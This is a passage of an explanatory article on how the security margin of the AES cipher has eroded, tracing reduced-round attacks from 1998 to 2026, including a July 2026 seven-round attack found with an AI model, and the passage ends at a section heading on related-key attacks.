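# How the security margins of standardised ciphers erode, and whether AI safety margins behave the same way

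## What is a cipher's security margin, and why do researchers attack weakened versions?

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Most modern ciphers repeat one simple step many times. Such a cipher's security margin is the number of repetitions it performs beyond those in the longest version anyone has successfully attacked. Cryptographers have published attacks on weakened versions for decades, and these show how margins change as methods improve. AI developers now make similar claims, for example that a model falls some way short of a dangerous ability, and it is an open question whether those margins behave the same way.

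### Blocks, keys and rounds

The best-known cipher of this type is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001 after an open competition. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed it and submitted it under the name Rijndael. NIST (2023) reissued the standard with only editorial changes, so attackers today face the same cipher as in 2001.

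AES is a block cipher that uses a key to turn one 128-bit block into another. The key can be 128, 192 or 256 bits long. AES-128, the version with the shortest key, has 2^128 possible keys.

One repetition of the scrambling step is a round, and AES-128 has ten. The cipher arranges the block as a four-by-four array of bytes. Each round first replaces every byte using a fixed table, then shifts the rows sideways by different amounts. Next, it mixes the four bytes of each column using a fixed formula, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones (the last round skips this mixing). Finally, it combines the array bit by bit with a subkey, which is a string of bits that a separate procedure called the key schedule derives from the key.

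No single round gives much protection. Changing one byte of Rijndael's input affects only four bytes after one round and all sixteen after two. Even then the output keeps patterns that an attacker can exploit, and more rounds are needed to hide them. It is hard to tell by inspection how many rounds are enough. In NIST's statistical tests, Rijndael's output looked random from the third round on, according to the agency's account of how it chose the cipher, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001). By then cryptanalysts already had attacks on six and seven rounds.

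### What an attack costs

Exhaustive search, which means trying every key, can in principle break any block cipher. For AES-128 it takes 2^127 trials on average. A method counts as an attack only if it needs less work than exhaustive search. An attack is a practical break if somebody could carry it out, and an academic break otherwise.

An attack requires time, data and memory, and *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), a report for NIST, gives the usual units. Time is the number of AES encryptions the attacker must compute. Data is the number of texts the attacker must obtain together with their encryptions under the secret key. Memory is the number of 128-bit blocks the attacker must store. Researchers write all three as powers of two.

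The most efficient attack on seven rounds of AES-128 listed in Mouha's survey needs 2^99 encryptions, 2^97 texts and 2^98 blocks (about 2^102 bytes) of memory. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020) puts the total capacity of all hard drives shipped in 2016 at around 2^72 bytes, about a billionth of what the attack needs.

A cipher has n bits of security when the best attack on it takes about 2^n operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the gap between 100 and 128 bits is much larger than it looks. The Bitcoin network gives a sense of scale, because its machines mostly evaluate a hash function, which is roughly the same kind of job as testing a key. Its average speed in late October 2026 was about 1.1 × 10^21 hashes a second, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). In *Universal security*, a half-joking note of 2013, Lenstra,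 Kleinjung and Thomé instead expressed the work as the amount of water that the energy it uses could bring to the boil.

| Operations | Time for the Bitcoin network, October 2026 | Water boiled, on the hardware of 2013 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | a billionth of a second | a third of a cup |
| 2^80 | 18 minutes | a day's rain on the Netherlands |
| 2^100 | 37 years | about a thousand Lake Genevas |
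| 2^128 | 10 billion years | all the water on Earth, 16,000 times over |

These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Mining chips cannot test AES keys, and the energy used by current chips would boil far less water. A single graphics card can test 2^40 keys of some older ciphers in under a minute, so the smallest searches don't need a network.

More and faster hardware lowers these figures, regardless of how well anyone understands AES. Aumasson estimated that the Bitcoin miners of his day would need about 2^38 years, or some 270 billion, to perform 2^128 operations. The 2026 network would need ten billion years, a loss of about five bits in under seven years. That is close to the two bits every three years that Mouha derives from Moore's law, though some of the increase in speed must come from miners adding machines.

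### Why break a weakened version?

Nobody has proved that AES-128 delivers 128 bits of security. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, treat that level as a conjecture based on a long run of cryptanalysis that appears to have stabilised. Many public-key systems have a partial proof, which shows that breaking the system would mean solving a mathematical problem people believe is hard. Such proofs need mathematical structure, which designers of ciphers like AES try to remove because attackers could exploit it, as Aumasson (2026) points out in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*.

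So confidence in a cipher has to come from failed attacks, but a failed attack on the full cipher doesn't show whether ten rounds are barely enough or twice what is needed. Researchers can sometimes break versions cut to five, six or seven rounds, and the point at which they stop succeeding gives a rough measure of the security margin. They also learn techniques that might later work against the full version.

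Aumasson sees a reduced-round attack as a disguised negative result, because the researchers failed to break the full cipher and are reporting how far they got. He counts most such papers as good news for the cipher's designers. A cipher with no published attacks should worry people, because it suggests that nobody competent has spent time on it.

Nechvatal and colleagues say it seems prudent to estimate how much security margin a cipher has left, because cryptanalysts habitually build on reduced-round attacks and attacks improve with time. They also acknowledge the real objection that a cipher with fewer rounds is a different algorithm, so the full version could be secure with n rounds even if the version with n − 1 is not.

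### The margin, and what it leaves out

Mouha defines a cipher's security margin as the number of "extra" rounds beyond those needed to withstand the best known attacks. AES-128 has ten rounds and the best known attacks break seven, so its margin is three. Across the three AES key sizes, the margin is three or four rounds. Mouha finds no consensus on what margin is acceptable, but says a margin of one round "can be considered to be risky".

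The same report warns against relying on this number, since no single figure can measure an algorithm's security. Even AES-128's margin of three rounds depends on which attacks are counted. It excludes a family of attacks that nominally covers all ten rounds, because these amount to exhaustive search with slightly less computation. It also assumes that the attacker targets a single key, drawn at random. Related-key attacks, in which the attacker sees texts encrypted under several keys with a known relation between them, give a different count. The margin also describes only the cipher's mathematics, not its implementation. An attacker who can time a careless implementation precisely enough may recover its key in minutes, regardless of the number of rounds.

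### How NIST used margins in 2000

NIST had to decide how much weight to give this measure when it chose among the five AES finalists. It wanted to know how likely someone was to find a shortcut against each full cipher within the next several decades. Nechvatal and colleagues report the counts at the time.

| Finalist | Full rounds | Rounds reached by attacks | NIST's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
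| MARS | 16 core rounds plus 16 mixing rounds | 11 of 16, 21 of 32 or 7 of 18, depending on the count | high |
| RC6 | 20 | 12, 14 or 15, depending on key size | adequate |
| Rijndael | 10, 12 or 14, depending on key size | 6–7 of 10, 7 of 12, 7–9 of 14 | adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 6, 8 or 9, depending on key size | high |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | high |

The MARS row shows one reason for NIST's distrust. MARS wraps its 16 main rounds in simpler ones that use no key, and it was unclear whether those should count. On the least favourable count, MARS had about 1.45 times as many rounds as the best attack reached, while Rijndael with a 128-bit key had 1.43 times as many. NIST called MARS's margin high and Rijndael's adequate, so the labels reflect judgement as well as arithmetic. Round counts are also hard to compare across ciphers, because MARS, RC6 and Twofish need two rounds to alter as much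 of the block as Rijndael or Serpent alters in one.

NIST also worried that a simple cipher, or one descended from a familiar design, attracts more attention in a short competition and so more attacks, while a novel design may look strong only because nobody has yet worked out how to attack it. Counting rounds also treats very different attacks alike. The seven-round attack on Rijndael-128 needed the encryptions of nearly every possible block, and many of the listed attacks would arguably have been harder to carry out than exhaustive search. The count also reveals little about resistance to methods not yet invented, which matters most to a buyer of a thirty-year standard. NIST used the raw numbers as a first approximation and conceded that rating the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

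Several commenters wanted NIST to add rounds, and some proposed requiring twice as many as the best attack had reached, but NIST declined. The commenters disagreed about how many rounds to add and to which ciphers, and any change would have invalidated much of the performance data, since a cipher's speed falls roughly in proportion to its rounds. Rijndael's designers also considered their margin sufficient. Rijndael won with ten rounds and a margin that critics considered low compared with the other finalists.

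*The Case for Serpent* (Anderson, Biham and Knudsen, 2000) had argued for the opposite trade. Serpent's designers thought 16 rounds were enough to make it secure at the time, but they specified 32 because they wanted the cipher to last at least a century. They feared that in perhaps fifty years mathematicians would find a purely theoretical attack on 16 rounds.

The team had seen this happen to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES. Cryptanalysts had found attacks on DES that needed impractical amounts of data, and the public heard that DES was broken. On this view, spare rounds protect a standard's reputation as well as its users' secrets. Anderson and colleagues added that the other finalists had no more margin than a 16-round Serpent would have, and that they should have more rounds too.

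### Two ways to lose margin

A cipher's security margin shrinks most obviously when an attack breaks more rounds than any earlier attack, which lowers the number of unbroken rounds. Attackers can also make progress without changing that number, by finding a way to break the same number of rounds with fewer resources.

Attacks on a cipher can improve without reducing its security margin, when that margin is counted in rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on seven rounds of AES-128, found by one of the company's AI models, that runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type, a saving of roughly eight to ten bits. The margin is still three rounds, and the attack still assumes that the attacker can obtain 2^105 encryptions of chosen texts.

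Sometimes a new test both covers more rounds and needs less data. In December 2026 Meta published a statistical test against a weakened form of another cipher, AEGIS-128L. According to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), the test covers four rounds, twice as many as the earlier one, and uses 65,536 encryptions, whereas the earlier one used every permitted input. Meta found no weakness in the full cipher.

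Reducing the work an attack requires matters partly because the attack can then be extended to more rounds. During the AES competition, cryptanalysts extended a six-round attack on Rijndael to seven rounds by guessing the subkey of the extra round and running the six-round attack for each guess. Guessing multiplied the work, but for 192-bit and 256-bit keys the total was still less than for exhaustive search. An attack that already requires nearly as much work as exhaustive search cannot be extended this way.

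### Aumasson's four grades

Rounds and exponents still leave open whether anyone should act on a new attack. Aumasson, who thinks most ciphers have more rounds than they need, proposes four grades for the state an attack leaves a cipher in:

- *Analyzed*: the attack is really no more efficient than a generic one such as exhaustive search, but it exploits something about the cipher's structure. His example is recovering a 128-bit key in time 2^100 with memory 2^80.
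- *Attacked*: the attack beats every generic method on paper and remains physically impossible. His example is time 2^220 against a 256-bit cipher.
- *Wounded*: the cost lies in a "danger zone" where further improvement could make the attack practical. His example is key recovery in time 2^100.
- *Broken*: someone could carry out the attack now or in the near future. His example is key recovery in time 2^80.

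Attacks that take time 2^100 appear under both the mildest grade and the second most serious one because they need different amounts of memory. Anyone who could afford 2^80 units of storage could instead buy processors and search for the key in parallel. Aumasson notes that 2^28 processors, about 270 million, could search for a 128-bit key in the time of 2^100 steps. Processors cost more than storage, but 2^80 is so much larger than 2^28 that the attack with the huge memory has no advantage over parallel search. By that reasoning, the seven-round attack on AES-128 in Mouha's survey, which needs 2^98 blocks of memory, would rate only as "analyzed" even if it worked on all ten rounds.

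Aumasson recommends doing nothing for the two milder grades. A wounded cipher may need replacing, depending on what it protects and for how long, and a broken one does. He concedes that the scale handles extreme cases badly. For example, some applications need only 80 bits of security, and a cipher built for them would count as broken from the start under his definitions.

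## How does an attack on a round-reduced cipher get cheaper from one paper to the next?

Published attacks on AES-128 reached seven rounds in 2000 and have gone no further, apart from near-exhaustive searches, which don't count towards the margin. But attacking those seven rounds now takes far fewer resources. One family of attacks, developed mainly in four papers published in 2008, 2010, 2013 and July 2026, shows how. Each paper builds on the one before and removes something the attacker had to guess or store.

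### A table of what four rounds can do

In a meet-in-the-middle attack, the attacker works forward from a cipher's input and backward from its output, guessing only the parts of the key needed for each, and checks whether the two results agree in between. The AES version adds a large precomputed table of everything four rounds in the middle of the cipher can produce.

Demirci and Selçuk, in *A Meet-in-the-Middle Attack on 8-Round AES* (2008), worked out how large this table must be. They considered 256 texts that differ only in one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values once. Encrypting these texts with four rounds of AES and recording one particular byte of each result gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 sequences of that length, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because each sequence depends on only 25 unknown bytes.

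The number 25 comes from how a change spreads through the cipher. In the first round, the varying byte affects the four bytes of one column, which add four unknown constants. In the second round, it affects all sixteen bytes, which add sixteen more. The byte the attacker records at the end depends on only four bytes of the third round, which add four key bytes, and the fourth round adds one more key byte.

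To attack seven rounds, the attacker puts one round in front of these four and two behind them, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute all 2^200 sequences and store them.
2. Guess a few key bytes at the start of the cipher. These determine which texts to choose so that only one byte varies after the first round. Obtain the encryptions of those texts.
3. Guess a few key bytes at the end, and use them to undo the last two rounds far enough to read off the byte of interest.
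4. Look up the resulting sequence in the table.

A correct guess always produces a match, while a wrong guess produces a roughly random sequence that has about a 2^-1848 chance of matching an entry.

The attacker guesses ten key bytes in all. Demirci and Selçuk estimate that this takes about 2^80 encryptions, or 2^72 with a shortcut they credit to Orhun Kara, and the attack needs only 2^32 chosen texts. But building the table takes 2^208 steps and storing it takes 2^206 blocks. AES-128 has only 2^128 keys, so the attack beat exhaustive search only for the longer key sizes. Even for those, the stated time of 2^72 excludes building the table, which Demirci and Selçuk list in a separate column because the attacker does it only once.

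### 2010: ignoring the order and choosing the pairs

Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir made the method usable against AES-128 in 2010. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, 2026) explains the two ideas that made this possible.

Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir removed the need to guess one of the ten key bytes, which saves a factor of 256. That byte determines only which text goes with which value of the varying byte, so a wrong guess just shuffles the 256 entries in the sequence. The three researchers replaced the sequence with a multiset, which records how often each value occurs but not the order, so shuffling leaves it unchanged. A multiset carries less information than a sequence, but there are still about 2^506 possible multisets, more than enough to distinguish a right guess from a wrong one.

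The other idea shrank the table. A 2009 refinement had already cut the 25 unknown bytes to 24 by recording differences between bytes instead of the bytes themselves. Sixteen of the 24 make up the full state of the cipher in the middle of the four rounds. To narrow down the values of these sixteen bytes, the attacker looks for a pair of texts that differ first in one byte, then in four, then in all sixteen, then in four again and finally in one.

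For a pair that follows this pattern, the difference arriving at the middle from above can take only 2^32 values, and so can the difference arriving from below. One layer of S-boxes, the fixed substitutions that replace each byte, separates the two differences. If the attacker knows the differences going into and coming out of an S-box, on average one input fits. The 2^64 possible combinations of differences therefore leave only about 2^64 values for the sixteen middle bytes, instead of 2^128, and the whole table shrinks from 2^192 entries to about 2^127.

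This approach needs much more data, because few pairs follow the pattern and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The basic attack needs about 2^113 chosen texts, compared with 2^32 for the 2008 attack. The table was also still slightly too large, at 2^129 blocks, so Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir stored only part of it and used more texts to make up for the missing entries. With data, time and memory balanced, the attack needs 2^116 texts, the time of 2^116 encryptions and 2^116 blocks of memory.

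This was the first attack in its family to beat exhaustive search on seven-round AES-128. Nasr and Carlini omit that qualification and call it the first such attack, but Demirci and Selçuk already cite one from 2000 that was marginally faster than exhaustive search. Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013), judged the 2010 attack no better than the impossible-differential attack, a rival method that discards every key that would lead to an impossible difference.

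### 2013: ten bytes instead of twenty-four

Derbez and colleagues noticed that the difference pattern restricts not only the sixteen middle bytes but also the other eight, which the 2010 attack had treated as free. The difference has to pass through S-boxes there too, so the bytes depend on one another. Once the attacker fixes eight byte values and two differences, all 24 unknowns are determined. These ten bytes allow 2^80 combinations, so the table shrank from about 2^127 entries to 2^80.

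The pattern also reduces the number of key guesses. The attacker still had to guess nine key bytes: four at the start of the cipher, four at the end, and one in the second-to-last round. For each pair of texts, only about 2^8 of the 2^32 possible values for the four starting bytes fit the pattern, and the same is true of the four at the end. The ninth byte can take any of its 2^8 values, so there are about 2^8 × 2^8 × 2^8 = 2^24 guesses per pair.

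With these savings the table was small and the guessing took only about 2^75 encryptions' worth of work, but the attack still needed 2^113 texts. It made sense to spend some time to save data. Derbez and colleagues relaxed the pattern so that the texts may differ in two bytes at an early stage instead of one, which makes suitable pairs easier to find. The number of texts fell to 2^105. In exchange the attacker has to examine 2^72 candidate pairs instead of 2^48, and the table grows to 2^88 entries, or 2^90 blocks. The time comes to

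2^72 pairs × 2^24 key guesses × 2^8 texts × 2^-5 = 2^99 encryptions.

The last factor converts S-box lookups into full encryptions. For each text, the attacker undoes only a small part of the cipher, which takes five lookups. A full ten-round encryption takes 160, so the factor is 5/160, or 2^-5.

The same paper also describes a version of the attack that uses less data but more memory. The difference pattern can start and end at various positions in the block, and an attacker who prepares a table for each of 2^8 variants needs 2^8 times fewer texts. This version takes 2^97 texts, 2^99 time and 2^98 memory, and Mouha's survey for NIST lists it as the most efficient.

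Derbez and colleagues reported that their attacks were optimal within the class they had adopted from 2010 work. Little changed for the next thirteen years. Derbez and Fouque later automated the search for such attacks, and another group found versions that need little data or little memory, but according to Nasr and Carlini, neither effort lowered the 2^99 figure at 2^105 texts.

### 2026: the Möbius bridge

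The 2026 attack avoids guessing the ninth key byte, using an idea that one of Anthropic's AI models found. This guess had been hard to avoid because an S-box lies between the byte and the point where the attacker looks for a match. A wrong guess changes the values and not just their order, so ignoring their order doesn't help. The older attack therefore tried all 256 possibilities.

The new attack exploits the structure of the AES S-box. AES treats each byte as a member of a finite field, a number system with 256 elements in which adding, multiplying and dividing always give another element. The S-box takes the reciprocal of its input and then applies a fixed rearrangement of bits, which is easy to undo. Nasr and Carlini note that the same structure gives AES provably strong resistance to attacks based on differences. It also reassured users that the designers had not hidden a weakness in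 an arbitrary-looking table.

The algebra is short. Adding in this field means combining bits with exclusive-or, so any value added to itself gives zero. Let *a* and *a* + *d* be two of the bytes just before the S-box. The table is built from differences such as *d*, while *a* itself is unknown. On the far side of the S-box, the attacker sees the two outputs with the same unknown key byte added to each. Adding the outputs together cancels the key byte, and undoing the fixed rearrangement of bits leaves

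1/*a* + 1/(*a* + *d*) = *d* / (*a*² + *ad*).

Taking the reciprocal gives a value *g* that the attacker can compute without knowing the key byte:

*g* = *a*²/*d* + *a*.

So each value on the attacker's side is the reciprocal of a value from the table's side, multiplied by *a*² and shifted by *a*. The same *a* applies to all 255 differences in the set. This kind of function is a Möbius transformation, hence the name "Möbius bridge".

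This is like having two lists of the same temperatures, one in Celsius and the other in an unknown scale. The individual numbers differ, but some properties don't depend on the scale. For example, if you divide the gap between two readings by the gap between two others, you get the same result in both lists.

The two lists are also in different orders, so the attacker can't tell which four readings to compare. Trying every combination would take about 2^29 operations per lookup. Nasr and Carlini give two ways around this. One adds up powers of all the gaps and takes ratios of the sums, so that the order doesn't matter and the unknown scale cancels. The other, which takes less computation, works out a scale and zero point from each list and uses them to convert that list to a standard form. Both methods give the attacker a fingerprint that doesn't depend on *a*.

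### What the missing guess costs

In the 2013 count, the bridge reduces the key guesses per pair from 2^24 to 2^16. With 2^72 pairs, the number of guess-and-lookup steps falls from 2^96 to 2^88. If each step took as much computation as before, the total would fall from 2^99 to 2^91.

But each guess takes more work with the new fingerprint. The 2013 attack needs 1,280 S-box lookups per guess, five for each of 256 texts. The obvious way of calculating the new fingerprint needs about 2^19 lookups, or half a million, which brings the total to 2^99.7, slightly worse than the attack it was meant to improve.

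The rest of the reduction comes from computing the fingerprint with less work. Computing several powers at once with a precomputed table reduces the work to about 1,690 lookups per guess, and the total to 2^91.4. Reusing work from one guess to the next and switching to the fingerprint that needs less computation reduces it to about 390 lookups per guess, for a total of 2^89.3. The lower total depends more heavily on how one weights operations other than S-box lookups, and Nasr and Carlini offer 2^91.4 to readers who distrust the more detailed count.

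Once the rest of the attack took so much less computation, building the table had to take less too. Derbez and colleagues estimated about sixteen encryptions per entry, so 2^88 entries would take 2^92 encryptions, more than the whole of the new guessing phase. The 2026 attack also reuses work when building the table, which therefore takes no more computation than the guessing.

Two smaller problems add to the memory and computation the attack needs. Zero has no reciprocal, so AES treats its reciprocal as zero, which breaks the formula in about half the cases. Nasr and Carlini handle this by storing a second fingerprint for every entry. Their first type of fingerprint is also short enough to match by accident about 2^80 times over the whole attack, whereas the multisets used in 2013 would practically never do so. Removing the false matches takes about 2^84 encryptions, which is small compared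 with the rest of the attack.

The trick works for only one byte. Nasr and Carlini point out that every other unknown byte passes through the column-mixing step before the point of comparison. That step combines four bytes, which destroys the simple relation the bridge depends on.

### The cross-ratio paper

Anthropic announced the Möbius bridge on 28 July 2026. The next day, a public archive of cryptography papers received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Both apply the same feature of the S-box to the same 2013 attack.

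The cross-ratio is a classical quantity calculated from four numbers, and every Möbius transformation leaves it unchanged. Bao and colleagues use this property to follow sets of four texts through the reciprocal step of the S-box, even though unknown key bytes surround that step. They report that this makes matching against the table more efficient and reduces both time and memory, in the preparation and in the attack itself. Nasr and Carlini claim a reduction only in time, for the version with 2^105 texts.

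The two groups probably arrived at the idea independently, since one day is very little time to write a paper that also contains two other techniques and new results on three and four rounds. Bao and colleagues note that the mathematics of the reciprocal was already well studied, but that its usefulness for this type of attack had "surprisingly remained unexamined". Everything needed for the improvement had been public since at least 2013.

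No improvement on either paper seems to have appeared so far. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026), presented at a conference in August 2026, includes a table of the best attacks on seven-round AES-128. For this family, the table still lists the 2013 version with 2^97 texts. It contains neither July result, although Eik List is also an author of the cross-ratio paper.

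### Which cost should count?

Whether the 2026 attack is better than the 2013 ones depends on which column of this table one reads.

| Attack on seven rounds | Chosen texts | Time | Memory in blocks | Largest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (longer keys only) | 2^32 | 2^72, plus 2^208 for the table | 2^206 | 2^208 |
| 2010, balanced | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2013, small table | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 | 2^105 |
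| 2013, fewer texts | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 | 2^99 |
| 2026, least time | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | about 2^90 | 2^105 |
| 2026, balanced | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 |

The 2026 attack is faster by a factor of 200 to 800. If data counts as well, its fastest version is no better than the 2013 attack it builds on, and that version needs 2^8 times as many texts as the other 2013 version. Nasr and Carlini concede that, with 2^105 texts, data remains the bottleneck and the overall complexity has not improved.

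Critics focused on the same number, the 2^105 texts the attack needs. The cryptographer Jon Callas wrote on a mailing list that the attack was "not really a big deal", partly because it covers only a reduced number of rounds and partly because nobody will ever collect that many texts (Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*). *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walkthrough of the attack, estimates that just transmitting that much data at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

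It is reasonable to treat data as a more serious constraint than computation, because attackers can buy more computers, but only the victim can supply texts encrypted under the victim's key. In the fastest version of the 2026 attack, the victim would perform between 12,000 and 53,000 encryptions for each one the attacker computes.

Researchers are inconsistent about whether an attack's time includes the victim's encryptions. Derbez and colleagues count them for their version with 2^113 texts, giving a time of 2^113, but leave them out for the version with 2^105 texts, giving 2^99. If they had counted them there too, the time would have been 2^105 in 2013, and the Möbius bridge would not have changed it. The time needed to build the tables is counted just as inconsistently. Sun and colleagues list the time of the 2013 attack with 2^97 texts as 2^99 + 2^100, and the larger part appears to be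 the time spent building the tables.

The type of data matters too, and all the attacks in the table assume that the attacker can choose the texts. Sun and colleagues adapted this method to an attacker who only observes random texts and their encryptions. On seven rounds, the adapted attack needs 2^124 texts, a sixteenth of all possible blocks, and takes 2^125.1 time, which is less than eight times faster than exhaustive search.

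The 2026 result is still an improvement despite the objection about data, because the time saved can be traded for a lower data requirement. Once guessing took less time, Nasr and Carlini could run more variants of the difference pattern side by side, which takes more memory but fewer texts. Their balanced version beats the 2013 attack that uses 2^97 texts on time, memory and data. The largest of the three figures falls by 2.7 bits, a factor of about 6.5. That improvement assumes that the fingerprints behave randomly, and a version without the assumption comes to 2^96.9.

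A factor of six is a small improvement to an attack that is impossible to carry out. Aumasson still considers the result noteworthy because new results on AES are rare, but he suggests it may be more significant that the AI model found no stronger attack and no attack on the full cipher.

How fast the erosion appears to be also depends on which resource requirement is measured. The largest of the three requirements for this family of attacks fell by 17 bits between 2010 and 2013, and by less than three bits over the next thirteen years. The time required at the data level of each paper's fastest attack fell by eight to ten bits in that second period.

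## How much of AES's margin has been lost since 1998?

When Daemen and Rijmen submitted Rijndael to the AES competition in 1998, the best attack they knew of broke six of the ten rounds in the 128-bit version. The margin has since fallen from four rounds to three. Cryptanalysts broke the seventh round in 2000, a year before NIST adopted the standard, and have not broken an eighth. AES-192 and AES-256 have lost more rounds of margin, and attacks on reduced-round versions have become much more efficient for every key length.

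### The attack record

Most of the figures below come from the surveys by Mouha and by Sun and colleagues. The seven-round figures for 2008 and 2010 come from a 2012 talk by Derbez and colleagues, and the July 2026 entry is the attack by Nasr and Carlini. The six-round figure for 2024 comes from *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of codebreaking tasks for AI models. An "adaptive" attacker chooses later texts after seeing the results for earlier ones. A dash marks a figure that the surveys leave out.

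| Year | Rounds | Key size | Attack model | Time | Data | Memory in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6 | any | chosen texts | 2^72 | 2^32 | about 2^32 |
| 2000 | 6 | any | chosen texts | 2^44 | 2^35 | about 2^32 |
| 2000 | 7 of 10 | 128 | chosen texts | 2^128 − 2^119 | 2^128 − 2^119 | – |
| 2008 | 7 of 10 | 128 | chosen texts | 2^117.2 | 2^112.2 | 2^112.2 |
| 2009 | 12 of 12 | 192 | related keys | 2^176 | 2^123 | 2^152 |
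| 2009 | 14 of 14 | 256 | related keys | 2^99.5 | 2^99.5 | 2^77 |
| 2010 | 7 of 10 | 128 | chosen texts | 2^110.2 | 2^106.2 | 2^90.2 |
| 2010 | 10 of 14 | 256 | related keys | 2^45 | 2^44 | 2^33 |
| 2011 | 10 of 10 | 128 | chosen texts (biclique) | 2^126.2 | 2^88 | 2^8 |
| 2013 | 7 of 10 | 128 | chosen texts | 2^99 | 2^97 | 2^98 |
| 2013 | 9 of 14 | 256 | chosen texts | 2^203 | 2^120 | 2^203 |
| 2014 | 9 of 12 | 192 | chosen texts | 2^182.5 | 2^117 | 2^165.5 |
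| 2016 | 10 of 14 | 256 | chosen texts | 2^253 | 2^111 | 2^211.2 |
| 2017 | 5 | any | adaptive | 2^31 | 2^11.3 | negligible |
| 2018 | 5 | any | chosen texts | 2^21.5 | 2^21.5 | 2^21.5 |
| 2019 | 5 | any | adaptive | 2^16.5 | – | – |
| 2024 | 6 | any | chosen texts | about 2^40 | – | – |
| July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 128 | chosen texts | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 2^105 | about 2^90 |
| August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 128 | known texts | 2^118.1 | 2^116.5 | 2^117.5 |

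Mouha warns that such entries are not strictly comparable, partly because the attacks may succeed with different probabilities. The complexity shown for the 2018 attack on five rounds, for example, is for recovering only three bytes of the key. Recovering the whole key has a complexity of up to about 2^25.5.

### Rounds lost at each key size

| Version | Full rounds | Reached in 1998 | Reached in 2000 | Reached by 2026 | Margin now |
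|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| AES-192 | 12 | 6 | 7 or 8 | 9 | 3 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

These counts cover single-key attacks and exclude biclique attacks. In 2000, NIST put the count for AES-192 at seven rounds. An eight-round attack also existed, but it needed nearly every possible plaintext.

The margin of AES-128 has not changed for a quarter of a century, while AES-256 has lost four of its original eight spare rounds. Part of the difference is because an attack on a longer key can take more computation and still beat exhaustive search. The nine-round attack on AES-192, for example, takes 2^182.5 encryptions, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every 128-bit key.

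The tenth round of AES-256 is the least certain entry in the table. The attack on it is only eight times faster than exhaustive search, and Sun and colleagues leave it out of their list, which stops at nine rounds for AES-256 and would give a margin of five rounds. The 2024 attacks they include cut the time for nine rounds from about 2^205 to 2^197, counting the time to build the attacks' tables in both cases, but none of them breaks an additional round.

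### Long pauses and sudden drops

The work needed to attack six rounds of AES fell by 28 bits in two years, from 2^72 in the Rijndael submission to 2^44 in 2000, and by another four bits over the next 24 years.

Attacks on five rounds improved on a different timetable. The best ones took about 2^32 operations from 2000 until 2017, when Lorenzo Grassi and colleagues published a previously unknown property of AES. At first it didn't look like much of a threat, because Grassi's own attack based on it was no faster than the old one and needed far more memory. In 2018 another group reworked the idea and broke five rounds about 500 times faster than before. Aumasson puts the requirements at 2^21.5 encryptions, three million chosen texts and 46 mebibytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop can supply. The group ran the attack against hundreds of random keys, and it succeeded about a quarter of the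 time with 2^22 texts and every time with 2^23. A year later the best attack took 2^16.5 operations.

That progress did not extend well to versions with more rounds. Aumasson reports that the 2018 method takes 2^80 operations on six rounds, which is far slower than the attack from 2000, although it uses fewer texts. On seven rounds it takes 2^146 operations, so it is faster than brute force only for 192-bit and 256-bit keys.

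The first seven-round attack on AES-128, in 2000, saved 1/512 of the work of exhaustive search. The attack time had fallen to 2^117 by 2008 and 2^99 by 2013. The next improvement, the Möbius bridge, came thirteen years later, in July 2026. Attacks on five, six and seven rounds improved in different years and mostly through different techniques, so a long period without progress at one number of rounds has been a poor guide to the others.

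### What one more round costs

Fluri and colleagues use AES to illustrate a threshold effect, in which removing slightly too much from a cipher makes it trivially weak. They put the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100. The figures in the last column below are for a machine that performs a billion encryptions a second, and they leave out the difficulty of obtaining the texts.

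| Rounds | Best time | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16.5 | less than a tenth of a millisecond |
| 6 | about 2^40 | 18 minutes |
| 7, as of 2013 | 2^99 | 20 trillion years |
| 7, as of July 2026 | 2^89.3 | 24 billion years |

The sixth round multiplies the work of an attack by about 2^24, and the seventh multiplies it by another 2^50 to 2^60. Beyond seven rounds, comparisons have to mix key sizes. The best attack on eight rounds of AES-192 in Mouha's survey takes 2^172 operations, which would be useless against a 128-bit key because trying every key takes only 2^128.

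The number of bits that each extra round adds varies, though, and it can shrink over time. The ninth round of AES-192 adds only about ten bits, because the nine-round attack uses relations between subkeys to shrink its precomputed table. In 2000 a seventh round added 84 bits to the time of the best six-round attack, and now it adds about 50. If data and memory count as well, it adds about 56, based on the balanced version of the 2026 attack. Three spare rounds therefore add far more security than the ratio of ten to seven suggests, but the number of bits they add can fall even if no more rounds are broken.

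### Related keys: all of AES-256 in 2^99.5

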